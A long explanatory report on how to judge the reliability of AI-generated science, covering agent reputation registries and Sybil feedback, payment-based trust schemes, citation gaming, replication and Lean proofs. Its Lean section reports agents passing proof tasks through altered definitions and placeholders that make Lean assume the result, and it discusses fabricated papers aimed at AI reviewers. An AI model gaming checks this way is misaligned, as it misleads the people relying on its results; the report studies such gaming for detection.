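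Voting didn't favour science much either. Wieczorek examined 357 posts about science and research and 2,526 replies. Posts about the agents themselves, such as their consciousness or what it is like to be an AI, tended to draw the most votes and comments. Posts on human matters and purely scientific posts tended to draw the fewest. By 3 March the site had 2.85 million agents but only 1.77 million posts, so at least a million agents had no posts.

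### A public register of agents

Votes on Moltbook affected what agents read. ERC-8004, a standard for three registries on a blockchain, was designed to let agents look up an unfamiliar agent's record before paying it for a service. A blockchain is a public ledger where anyone can add entries for a small fee and nobody can delete them.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The number is a token that the owner can sell, and the feedback attached to it goes to the buyer. In the Reputation Registry, any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can give the agent a score, with up to two tags for what the score measures. A reviewer can later revoke a score, but the entry remains visible. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a rerun by someone who has money at stake,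 or a cryptographic proof.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied how people used the standard on three blockchains from its launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May 2026. They collected every entry in the first two registries, along with the files they linked to, the fees and related payments. They found no working Validation Registry, which was designed for outcome evidence, on any chain, so agents had only one another's opinions to rely on.

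| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
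| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents may not be working agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file. Across the three chains, only about 12,000 of 173,473 had a valid file that declared at least one service. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the classification used for the figures only checks that the file lists one. A single stock description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", appeared on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB.

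A more basic problem than dishonesty was that reviewers used the same field for marks out of five, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The scales could differ even within one tag. On Ethereum, scores tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or more. The average of such scores has no clear meaning, even after filtering by tag.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* scores that average *m*, a reviewer can move the average to any target τ with one score of

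(*n* + 1) × τ − *n* × *m*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would stop that trick, but an attacker could still add perfect scores. To raise the average from *m* to τ takes

*n* × (τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with four scores averaging 80 needs four perfect ones to reach 90, and an agent with 400 such scores needs 400. Few agents had anything like that many. Among scores that looked like marks out of 100, the median agent on each chain needed just one more perfect score to reach 90. At the fees in the table, that costs between a quarter of a cent and five and a half cents. On Base, the median agent that had received any payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it had taken in about 70 cents, some 259 times the cost of the rating.

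Reviewers also did not have to show that they had used an agent. At least 98.7 per cent of the records on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. To see whether reviewers had paid without mentioning it, Xiong and colleagues searched Base for the kind of transfers that agents use to pay for services. They found none from 93.8 per cent of reviewers, though some of these may have honestly reviewed a free service or paid another way. A declared payment also proved little, since nobody verified it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the records with a declared proof of payment, the same share as for records with no evidence.

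### How sure is the count of Sybils?

To produce their figures for Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account. A new account needs currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it the first coins. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to A's group. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way, even across chains.

A shared funder is only a reason for suspicion. The study had no independent list of real and fake reviewers and gives no error rate. The method can wrongly flag honest reviewers, because an exchange may pay out many strangers' withdrawals from one account, and a platform may set up accounts for its customers. It can also miss fake reviewers, since a careful attacker would fund each account from a different place. The paper's own phrase "candidate coordinated campaign", used at one point, describes the findings better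 than its headline about Sybil behaviour.

The linked reviewers' behaviour makes the innocent explanations harder to believe, at least for the largest groups. On BNB, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. These records made up about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, a single operator used a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. The main rule leaves out accounts funded by smart contracts, so finding this group required separate tracing.

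Some flagged feedback doesn't look like self-promotion. Xiong and colleagues recalculated agents' averages without the flagged scores wherever other feedback remained. On Ethereum the median agent lost 11 points, as expected if the flagged scores had inflated its average. Among agents that offered a service, the median loss was 15.9 points. On BNB the median agent gained 9.1 points because the flagged reviewers had been pulling averages down, and on Base the change was close to zero. A script that gives every agent the same scores would produce that pattern. Whatever the motive, the flagged reviewers supplied nearly all the feedback on BNB and Base, so most rated agents there have no score without them.

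Comparing the same agent's scores across chains is a simpler test that doesn't require identifying Sybils. Some agents report being registered on more than one chain, and if feedback reflected their quality, an agent that did well on one should tend to do well on another. The correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents with feedback on both BNB and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base. Neither differs reliably from zero. These results are weaker evidence against the feedback than they seem, because nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB, which leaves little variation to compare, and reviewers on different chains measured different things.

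The standard's designers did not present the plain average as a verdict on an agent. They warn in the specification that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, require anyone requesting a summary to choose which reviewers to include, and leave serious scoring to outside services. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to judge reviewers don't exist yet. An agent that needs a list of trustworthy reviewers must still find a source for it, just as EigenTrust needs a source for its pre-trusted members.

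### Ratings taken from payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task that anyone can verify. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, go further and drop ratings. They did the research at Circle, which issues the digital dollar in which agents make most of these payments, and they infer what buyers think of a service from where the money went. (They also dismiss voluntary ratings as too rare to use, at fewer than 4,000. The ERC-8004 study they cite for this counted 155,300, so the smaller number fits Ethereum alone.)

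The data cover x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request when making it. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers. These payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin ranks providers by starting from those that a particular buyer has already paid. It finds those providers' other customers and looks at where else those customers spend money. Each buyer therefore gets its own ranking, as each user of EigenKarma does. Ranking providers by revenue or number of customers instead would be easy to cheat, because a provider can open a thousand accounts, pay itself from each, and get back all the money except the fees.

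In an example from the paper, a buyer has paid $4 to a provider it knows. A second customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a newcomer, and a third has paid $1 to each. The method treats each payment as a pipe that can carry that many dollars. The newcomer's score for this buyer is the most money that could flow from the buyer to the newcomer through the known provider and its other customers. The pipes through those customers could carry $9, but the buyer's own pipe carries only $4, so the score is 4. This limit often causes ties, and it gave several providers the same score for 78 per cent of the buyers in the test. Two variants loosen the limit and give the newcomer scores of 5 and 8.

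A forger can still create a thousand customers who pay a fake newcomer. But the newcomer gains no score from them unless they have also paid the known provider, and the forger doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three versions, a fake provider's score can't exceed what the forger has spent at providers the buyer knows, however many identities the forger creates.

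They then tested how well the rankings predicted the next new provider that each of 813 buyers paid, and calculated what it would cost a simulated attacker to rank first for every buyer. The buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

| Ranking by | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of taking first place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
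| Anduin, best variant | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin predicts no better than counting customers in common, but cheating it costs 23 times as much. The large sum in the first row is misleading because the attacker would have to overtake one exceptionally popular provider, while a place in the top ten costs $848.

The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already knows. An attacker could get around this by selling a decent service for a few weeks, becoming a known provider, and then collecting the money that its fake customers spend there. Malicious EigenTrust members similarly earned trust by uploading genuine files.

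A more basic limit is that the accuracy test measures whether the ranking predicts whom a buyer pays next, not whether it identifies who does good work. A buyer may pay once, get a useless answer and never return, and Anduin would still count the payment in the provider's favour. In 51 per cent of the buyer-provider pairs, the buyer paid only once. When Ramji and colleagues counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, the share of correct first places rose from 22.8 to 25.5 per cent, perhaps because coming back is a better sign of satisfaction. The 813 buyers are also unusual. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data at that point, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month, and these 813 were the ones who tried an established provider that was new to them.

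*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a second payment-based design, limits how much honest buyers can lose rather than ranking providers. Each agent extends a fixed dollar amount of trust to agents it has dealt with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links has enough trust available to cover it. That trust is then tied up until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees it, and bad feedback permanently removes it. If honest agents have only two links to a forger's network, each worth $10, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk there at any one time, whether the forger runs four identities or 10,000.

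Zhang and colleagues report that approving a common payment this way costs 4 to 21 cents. That is several times the median payment in Anduin's data, so the method would suit larger purchases. It also requires a few honest agents to start the network.

### What could take the place of payments in science?

Anduin's guarantee holds because a forger must pay someone else to gain credit. Votes and citations don't require such a payment. Tern's operator could open a thousand accounts and have each one cite the cerium oxide for little more than the cost of generating the text, which in Anduin's terms would be equivalent to a provider paying itself.

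When other laboratories build on a result, their work comes closer. Suppose a laboratory uses Tern's oxide as the base for its own catalyst. It spends money on cerium and furnace time, none of which goes to Tern, and using the oxide again for a second project would be even better evidence. However, this spending leaves no public record. If the laboratory simply declared it, the repository would have another claim that nobody had verified, like the payment proofs on Base.

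Many laboratories share large instruments, such as the X-ray sources that materials scientists use to study a sample's structure. The facility that runs such an instrument is an outside party that knows who booked it and could publish which claim each booking was for. A forger could still book time, but would have to pay the facility and bring a sample. This would cover most of the expense of a real test, so the repository would do better to ask for the measurement than for the booking.

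Even a reliable record of use would have gaps. A laboratory can work with a faulty result for months before noticing, and until it reports the failure, its spending looks like a recommendation. The record would also have far fewer entries than Anduin, which had 66 million payments to draw on and still can't rank anything for a buyer with no history, or rate a provider that none of the buyer's fellow customers has tried. Laboratories build on a handful of new results a year, so for most new claims no chain of past work would connect the reader to the producer.

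## Does a researcher's record predict whether the next result holds?

Human researchers have been scored for decades, mostly by how often other papers cite their work. The best-known score is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations but not all five have at least five. Hiring committees also look at the researcher's university and at the journals that published the work. They often judge a journal by its impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year.

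All of this is opinion evidence. A citation counts the same whether the citing paper builds on a result, mentions it in passing or reports that it failed. By publishing its measurements, the laboratory that found no advantage in Tern's cerium oxide would have added one to Tern's citations. The h-index also almost never falls, so a researcher who is wrong for the next ten years keeps the number earned in the last ten. (Traxia, one of the systems designed for AI-generated science, gives agents an h-index too.)

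Citations could still track reliability if scientists mostly cited work that turned out to be sound. Checking this requires published results that someone has tested.

### How often published results hold up

One set of replications comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the size first reported. With each paper counted once, 49.3 per cent produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

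The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and found rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The most lenient criterion pools the new data with the old, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. A researcher with ten tested results might have three successes under one criterion and seven under another, for a beta score of 0.33 or 0.67. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second study may have differed in some way that nobody thought important.

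Few researchers have even two tested results. Even among 89 highly cited clinical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24. For most human scientists, then, nobody could compute a beta score from outcome evidence, and anyone studying authors' records has to find a substitute for the missing tests.

### Authors' records and predicted replication

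In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (2023), Wu, Yang and Uzzi used a machine-learning model to estimate whether papers would replicate. They trained it to predict success from a paper's wording, using papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate. They then ran it on 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in twenty years. The average paper got a 42 per cent chance of replicating, according to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), an article from Uzzi's own business school.

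Papers scored higher if their authors had published more and had a greater citation impact. The prestige of an author's university and the paper's own citation count made no difference. Papers with more media attention tended to score lower. If these results are right, a researcher's record gives some indication of whether their next result will hold.

However, the study relates authors' records to a model's predictions, and the model is fallible. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt it in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found 37 duplicates among its 388 training entries, along with three papers labelled as both successes and failures. Their direct copy classified 63 per cent of papers correctly, and a cleaned-up version 70 per cent. In a literature where 42 per cent of papers replicate, predicting failure every time would be right 58 per cent of the time.

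They also found that the predictions followed features of style, such as how many nouns a text contained and how many people, places and organisations it named. This could explain the finding about authors, because experienced researchers may write in a way that the model has learned to associate with success. They would then get higher scores even if their results were no sounder than anyone else's. Kellogg Insight also reports that it didn't seem to matter whether a paper's first author was a novice or a senior scholar. Both findings can be true, because a long career is not the same as a long list of publications, but together they give little support for trusting a result because its author is senior.

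The SCORE replications would allow a more direct test, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones. Tyner and colleagues didn't look for predictors of success themselves, but they mention a first exploration of the data by Abatayo and colleagues, which found only modest correlations between replication and several other possible signs of credibility.

### Citations before and after a failure

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations for 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. A typical recent paper in the leading psychology journals in the sample received only three to six citations a year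 in total.

The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in the psychology project alone it was small and not statistically significant. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, analysed 190 replications in psychology and neighbouring fields, some of them from that same project, and found that citations didn't predict whether a result replicated. Papers in journals with higher impact factors seemed to replicate less often, though the evidence for this was weak.

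In systems biology, the relationship is reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compared computer models of living systems that other people could reproduce with models they couldn't. Between 2013 and 2020, the reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30 per cent more. A model that runs is easier to build on, so citations in that field may partly record use, which is closer to the payments that Anduin counts than to praise. Few people who cite a psychology experiment need it to work in their own laboratory.

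*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* gives a reason to expect citations in general to be a weak guide to whether results hold. Scientists choose what to cite mainly to persuade readers of their own argument, and only secondarily for its validity. They may therefore cite a striking result that supports their argument whether or not anyone has repeated it.

A reputation score should at least fall when a result fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after the failed replications appeared, and only 12 per cent of the later citing papers they read acknowledged the failure. With a larger sample, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) found that citations to 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate dropped by an average of 14 per cent, and that the drop grew with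 time. After a drop of that size, an author's h-index would still rise, but a little more slowly.

### One manuscript under two names

Citations come after publication, but a researcher's name can affect the evidence earlier, when reviewers judge the work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith is a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper, and the team varied which author's name, if any, the reviewers saw.

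The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to review a manuscript without knowing either author's name. Some then received a copy that named one author, and others received an anonymous copy.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

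Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although every copy had the same data and conclusions.

This was one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate. The penalty for being unknown is also less certain than the advantage of being known. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who accepted it judged the paper more leniently, and his results no longer differed significantly from those of the anonymous version, while Smith's advantage remained. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a larger study covering 71 computer-science conferences, also suggests that being known helps. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names.

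It can be reasonable to expect more of a laureate's paper before reading it, but recording the resulting review as fresh evidence causes a problem. Suppose a repository counts every review that doesn't recommend rejection as a success, and each author submits ten papers exactly as good as this one. With one review per paper, Smith would average 7.7 successes and Inoua 3.5, for beta scores of about 0.73 and 0.37. The repository would rate Smith about twice as reliable as Inoua for equally good work, and the next reviewers would see those scores. The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency for credit to go to those who already have it the Matthew effect. A score built on reviews can avoid this feedback loop only if the reviewers don't know whose work they are judging.

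### Betting on replications

Specialists do much better when asked whether a particular study will replicate. In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade contracts that pay out only if a given study replicates. If a contract that would pay $1 sells for 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of replication at about 30 per cent. Trading takes place before the replication, so the traders can't know the result.

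All 80 papers that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied had gone through prediction markets. The prices were a good guide to which papers would replicate, and they carried information beyond the original studies' statistical power. The papers that traders doubted were cited more than the others.

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on data from four replication projects. The models predicted about 70 per cent of outcomes correctly, which the team described as similar to the accuracy of prediction markets. In a further project, for which the team registered its predictions in advance, the models were right 71 per cent of the time.

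A forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time is useful for choosing which claims to test. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true, and the forecast is equally accurate for true and false claims. It will classify 50 claims as true, and 35 of them will be. A laboratory that tests only those 50 will confirm 70 per cent of the claims it tests, compared with 50 per cent if it chose claims at random.

Each of these forecasts concerns a single claim. Traders can see who wrote a paper, and the name may affect the price, but they can also consider whether the sample was too small or the effect too surprising, which an h-index doesn't measure. However, Kellogg Insight describes these markets as needing perhaps a hundred experts to review each paper, which rules them out for most papers written by people and certainly for the output of thousands of agents.

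Expert reviewers let many shaky results through, which is odd if experts can tell which results are shaky. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept a lower standard of reliability when a result is more interesting. They can't test this with their data, but it fits the pattern of citations and prices. It would mean that a journal's editors could know a result is doubtful and still have good reason to publish it, since the journal's score depends on citations.

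### Goodhart's law in science

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for raising it. Citations may have been a fair sign of good work when nobody's job depended on them, but universities now use them in hiring and promotion, and Dougherty and Horne note that advice on how to game them is easy to find.

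The law can apply even when nobody cheats. Suppose a careful laboratory publishes four papers a year, of which 80 per cent hold up, and a hasty one publishes ten, of which 40 per cent hold up. If every paper gets 20 citations, the careful laboratory gets 80 a year and the hasty one gets 200. A committee that counts citations will hire people from the hasty laboratory, who will bring its habits with them and may sincerely believe they are doing good science.

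Pressure to publish positive results has affected the statistics that papers report. In a sample of 200 papers from the SCORE collection, about 90 per cent of the results were statistically significant, although studies in these fields often look for small effects. Dougherty and Horne used data from a program that recalculates the statistics in published articles. Among the results that were not significant on recalculation, the articles had reported 4.8 per cent as significant. They had made the opposite mistake with only 0.3 per cent of significant results. Honest mistakes should occur at more similar rates in both directions, so some of these researchers were probably rounding in their own favour or checking only the disappointing results.

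Researchers can deliberately inflate their h-index with a citation ring, a set of papers that all cite one another. If one author writes all *n* papers in a ring, each paper has *n* − 1 citations and the author has an h-index of *n* − 1. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé demonstrated this with a program that generates scientific-sounding nonsense. He used it to produce about a hundred papers by an invented author named Ike Antkare, then put them online, where Google Scholar counted their citations to one another and gave Antkare an h-index of 94.

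The trick works because the h-index gives every citation the same weight. EigenTrust would have given Antkare's papers almost no trust, since nobody outside the group cited them. Real citation rings are harder to spot because they spread the citations over several authors or journals (A cites B, B cites C and C cites A) and mix in ordinary citations.

Some rings also supply their own reviewers. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after uncovering a network of as many as 130 false or borrowed identities, some of which were used to review the papers. This was effectively a Sybil attack that required only email addresses.

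Paper mills write papers, often with invented data or recycled images, and sell authorship to people who need publications for a degree or a promotion. Some also sell citations. In 2023 Wiley retracted more than 8,000 papers from its Hindawi journals, and many of those papers showed signs of paper-mill activity or manipulated reviewing. Until a publisher notices a bought paper, it adds as much to its author's record as a real one, and the author may already have been promoted by the time it is caught.

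### What the numbers leave out

Defenders of scientific reputation can reply that scientists don't rely much on these numbers. A chemist deciding whether to believe a result asks who did the measurements, and remembers that one group always calibrates its instruments while another has had to correct three papers. The people in these groups spent years in training and could lose their careers.

The prediction markets support part of this reply. Specialists do know things about the reliability of research that citation counts don't show. But Huber and colleagues found that a famous name can sway specialists even while they are looking at the evidence that should settle the matter. Informal reputation may therefore be accurate when colleagues have watched a group's methods, and much less accurate when they know a famous researcher only from prize announcements.

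Insiders' judgments also spread poorly beyond their own circle. The people who keep citing failed experiments may never have heard what insiders think of those experiments. Written scores exist to help readers such as a graduate student in another country or a chemist reading a biology paper, who have no access to the conversations in which a field decides whom to believe.

Bad results threaten a researcher's career only in a narrow range of cases. The researcher at the centre of the SAGE case resigned from his university post. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also cite earlier work showing that retracted papers receive significantly fewer citations. But journals mostly reserve retraction for fraud and serious error, and a result that fails to replicate usually stays in print and on its author's list of publications. That is often fair, since an honest and careful scientist can be unlucky, but the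 severe penalties therefore discourage fabrication more than haste.

An AI research agent has little of this informal reputation. People can read its logs, which are often more detailed than any human's notebook, but nobody has worked with it for ten years, and its habits may change when the operator replaces the language model. A journal can retract an agent's paper as easily as a human's. Human authors check their data partly because they fear that a retraction would hurt their job prospects. An agent has no career to protect, so only its operator can have a reason to fear a retraction.

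## What can count as evidence that an AI-generated result is right?

Most readers know an AI research agent only by its output, so they must judge its results by the checks they have passed. Passing a check is strong evidence that a result is right if right results pass far more often than wrong ones. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for right results divided by the pass rate for wrong ones.

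Suppose Tern posts a claim of a kind that is right one time in five, so the odds that it is right are 1 to 4. If nine in ten right claims pass a laboratory test and one in ten wrong claims also passes, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, or a 69 per cent probability that the claim is right. A lenient reviewer who approves eight in ten right claims and five in ten wrong ones has a ratio of only 1.6, so approval raises the probability from 20 to 29 per cent. A voter who likes right and wrong claims equally often has a ratio of 1, so the vote leaves the probability at 20 per cent.

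Here are the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions | The formal statement may not match the claim | Low once a formal proof exists, but writing one can take days or far longer |
| Replication | The claim held up on new data | Both studies may share a mistake, or the second may have been lucky | High, with weeks to years of work |
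| Reproduction | The code and data give the reported numbers | The analysis may be wrong, or the data invented | Low to moderate, hours to days |
| Expert review | A specialist saw no fatal flaw | Most errors in the details | High, weeks to months |
| Review by AI | A language model found the paper convincing | Invented results, and mistakes that models share | Very low, minutes |
| Votes | Readers liked the claim | Nearly everything, if the voters didn't test it | Almost nothing, hours |

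The order isn't strict. A proof can only establish a mathematical claim, so it can't show whether Tern's oxide works. A good reader can also notice a flaw that a rerun would repeat, as the graders did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so readers needn't trust the author as long as the proof uses no unproved assumptions. When only people have read a proof, errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives the example of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory. It appeared in 2010, and other researchers used it widely before someone found a gap in the proof thirteen years later.

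Lean checks only the formal statement, though, and someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. "Every even number that is also odd is prime" is true because no number is both, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Joseph Miller (2026) encountered a similar problem when formalizing a derivation in kinetic theory, which describes large numbers of moving particles. Lean accepted a statement that held only because it covered no function except the zero function, and a human reviewer caught the error.

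Language models sometimes produce such proofs by taking shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) of a research swarm (a large group of agents working together) that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition. They also cite an audit by Vamshi and Yang (2026) that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one model because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, which exposes the placeholder but not an altered definition, because the proof of the altered statement is valid.

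A repository that records only "Lean proof: yes" would have counted all of those as successes. It also needs to record who compared the formal statement with the claim. This comparison takes much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

### Strong and weak evidence from one producer

Results from the same producer can have very different kinds of evidence behind them. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of coding agents a topic or a whole field, told them to make progress, and supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced enough material for 45 papers in optimization theory and physical science. Some of the main results have Lean proofs, while others have only numerical tests and reviews by other agents. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, which nobody has run. The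 researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they had not yet compared the Lean statements with the drafts.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 has the same mixture on a larger scale. All came from one unreleased model, but only some have Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said the others could contain errors. The company credits the same model with a proof, announced in September, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Lean checked the proof within a day, but mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report weeks later, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

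Even if every manuscript with a Lean proof turned out to be correct, the rest might be less reliable. The producer may have formalized the results it was surest of, or those that were easiest to write in Lean, and either choice would make the proved results a poor sample of the others. The repository could avoid this problem by having someone check a random sample of the remaining manuscripts.

### Rerunning an analysis

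Few published results come with a formal proof, but many come with data and code, or a promise to share them. In 2018 Stodden, Seiler and Ma requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent.

Reruns used to be rare, partly because each took a person days or weeks. Agents have become much better at them. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations, the best score rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 78 per cent with a model from late 2025. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced, and the agents largely recovered the published results.

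The agents sometimes failed because of their own mistakes and sometimes because the paper left out necessary details. So one failed rerun by an agent is weak evidence against a result. If a repository counted every such failure against the producer, a careful producer could lose points because of a checker's mistake. A second agent or a person should review the failure before it affects the producer's score.

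A successful rerun can also mislead. Suppose a faulty filter in Tern's code drops every simulation in which the oxide corrodes. A student who reruns the code will get the same impressive number. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the filter and ask why it is there. Agents can do some of this checking. Haonan Huang (2026) had an agent attempt selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics, and it raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. These concerns aren't confirmed errors, but a person can use them to decide what to check.

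Comparing a paper with its code can also expose numbers that no experiment produced. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built FabScore to do this. The program extracts each numerical result from an AI-written paper, and a coding agent reads and runs the code to see where the number came from. Each number then gets one of six verdicts, which cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable results. Covering unverifiable results matters because leaving out the code would otherwise be a good way to hide fabricated numbers.

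### Can agents collect new data?

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) measured how well agents can replicate claims from the social and behavioural sciences, some of which had replicated and some of which had not. The agents were good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find the new data that a replication needs.

A replication is stronger evidence than a rerun because it uses new data. An agent that can't find new data may fall back on the original dataset. The result is then a reproduction, even if the agent labels it a replication. A repository should therefore record where a replication's data came from.

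### Reviews by people and by models

When nobody has tested a result, readers often rely on review. But in controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little.

Models are quicker, and some repositories already let them decide what to publish. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a site for work by people and AI agents where five language models vote on each submission, and three votes in favor are enough to publish it. The standard for papers is just below that of a typical workshop. The team tried the panel on ten papers by The AI Scientist. An AI reviewer then criticized the papers, an AI system revised them, and the panel voted again.

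| Papers accepted, out of ten | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Revised version | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 |

Acceptance of research proposals also rose, from none of 84 to 45 per cent.

Two of the panel's five models gave every revised paper the same verdict. DeepSeek V3 accepted them all and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted none, so a paper needed approval from two of the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved only two papers, so at least five of the seven successes depended on approval from both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company.

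It is also unclear what had improved, because the experiment measured how models judged the papers, and nobody tested whether the revised results were more likely to be right. In direct comparisons, two models preferred the revised paper to the original 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Both figures rose to 100 per cent when the revised paper came with a letter answering the reviewer's criticisms, although such a letter is no evidence that the result is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple majority voting may lack objectivity. The site marks papers that pass the panel as provisionally accepted until enough outside reviewers have assessed them.

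Models, like the people Huber and colleagues studied, can also be swayed by who wrote a paper. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) varied the authors' affiliation, reputation and gender across 27,090 evaluations of economics papers. The model could tell strong papers from weak ones, but its judgments showed biases. Hiding the author's name from an AI reviewer is easy, so a repository should normally do it.

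### Fabricated papers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested AI reviewers on machine-learning papers that GPT-5 had written with invented results and no experiments. The reviewers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The team first ran them on 200 real submissions to the ICLR conference. A pass mark of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 32 per cent. Papers that averaged at least 6.67 had at least an even chance of acceptance by people.

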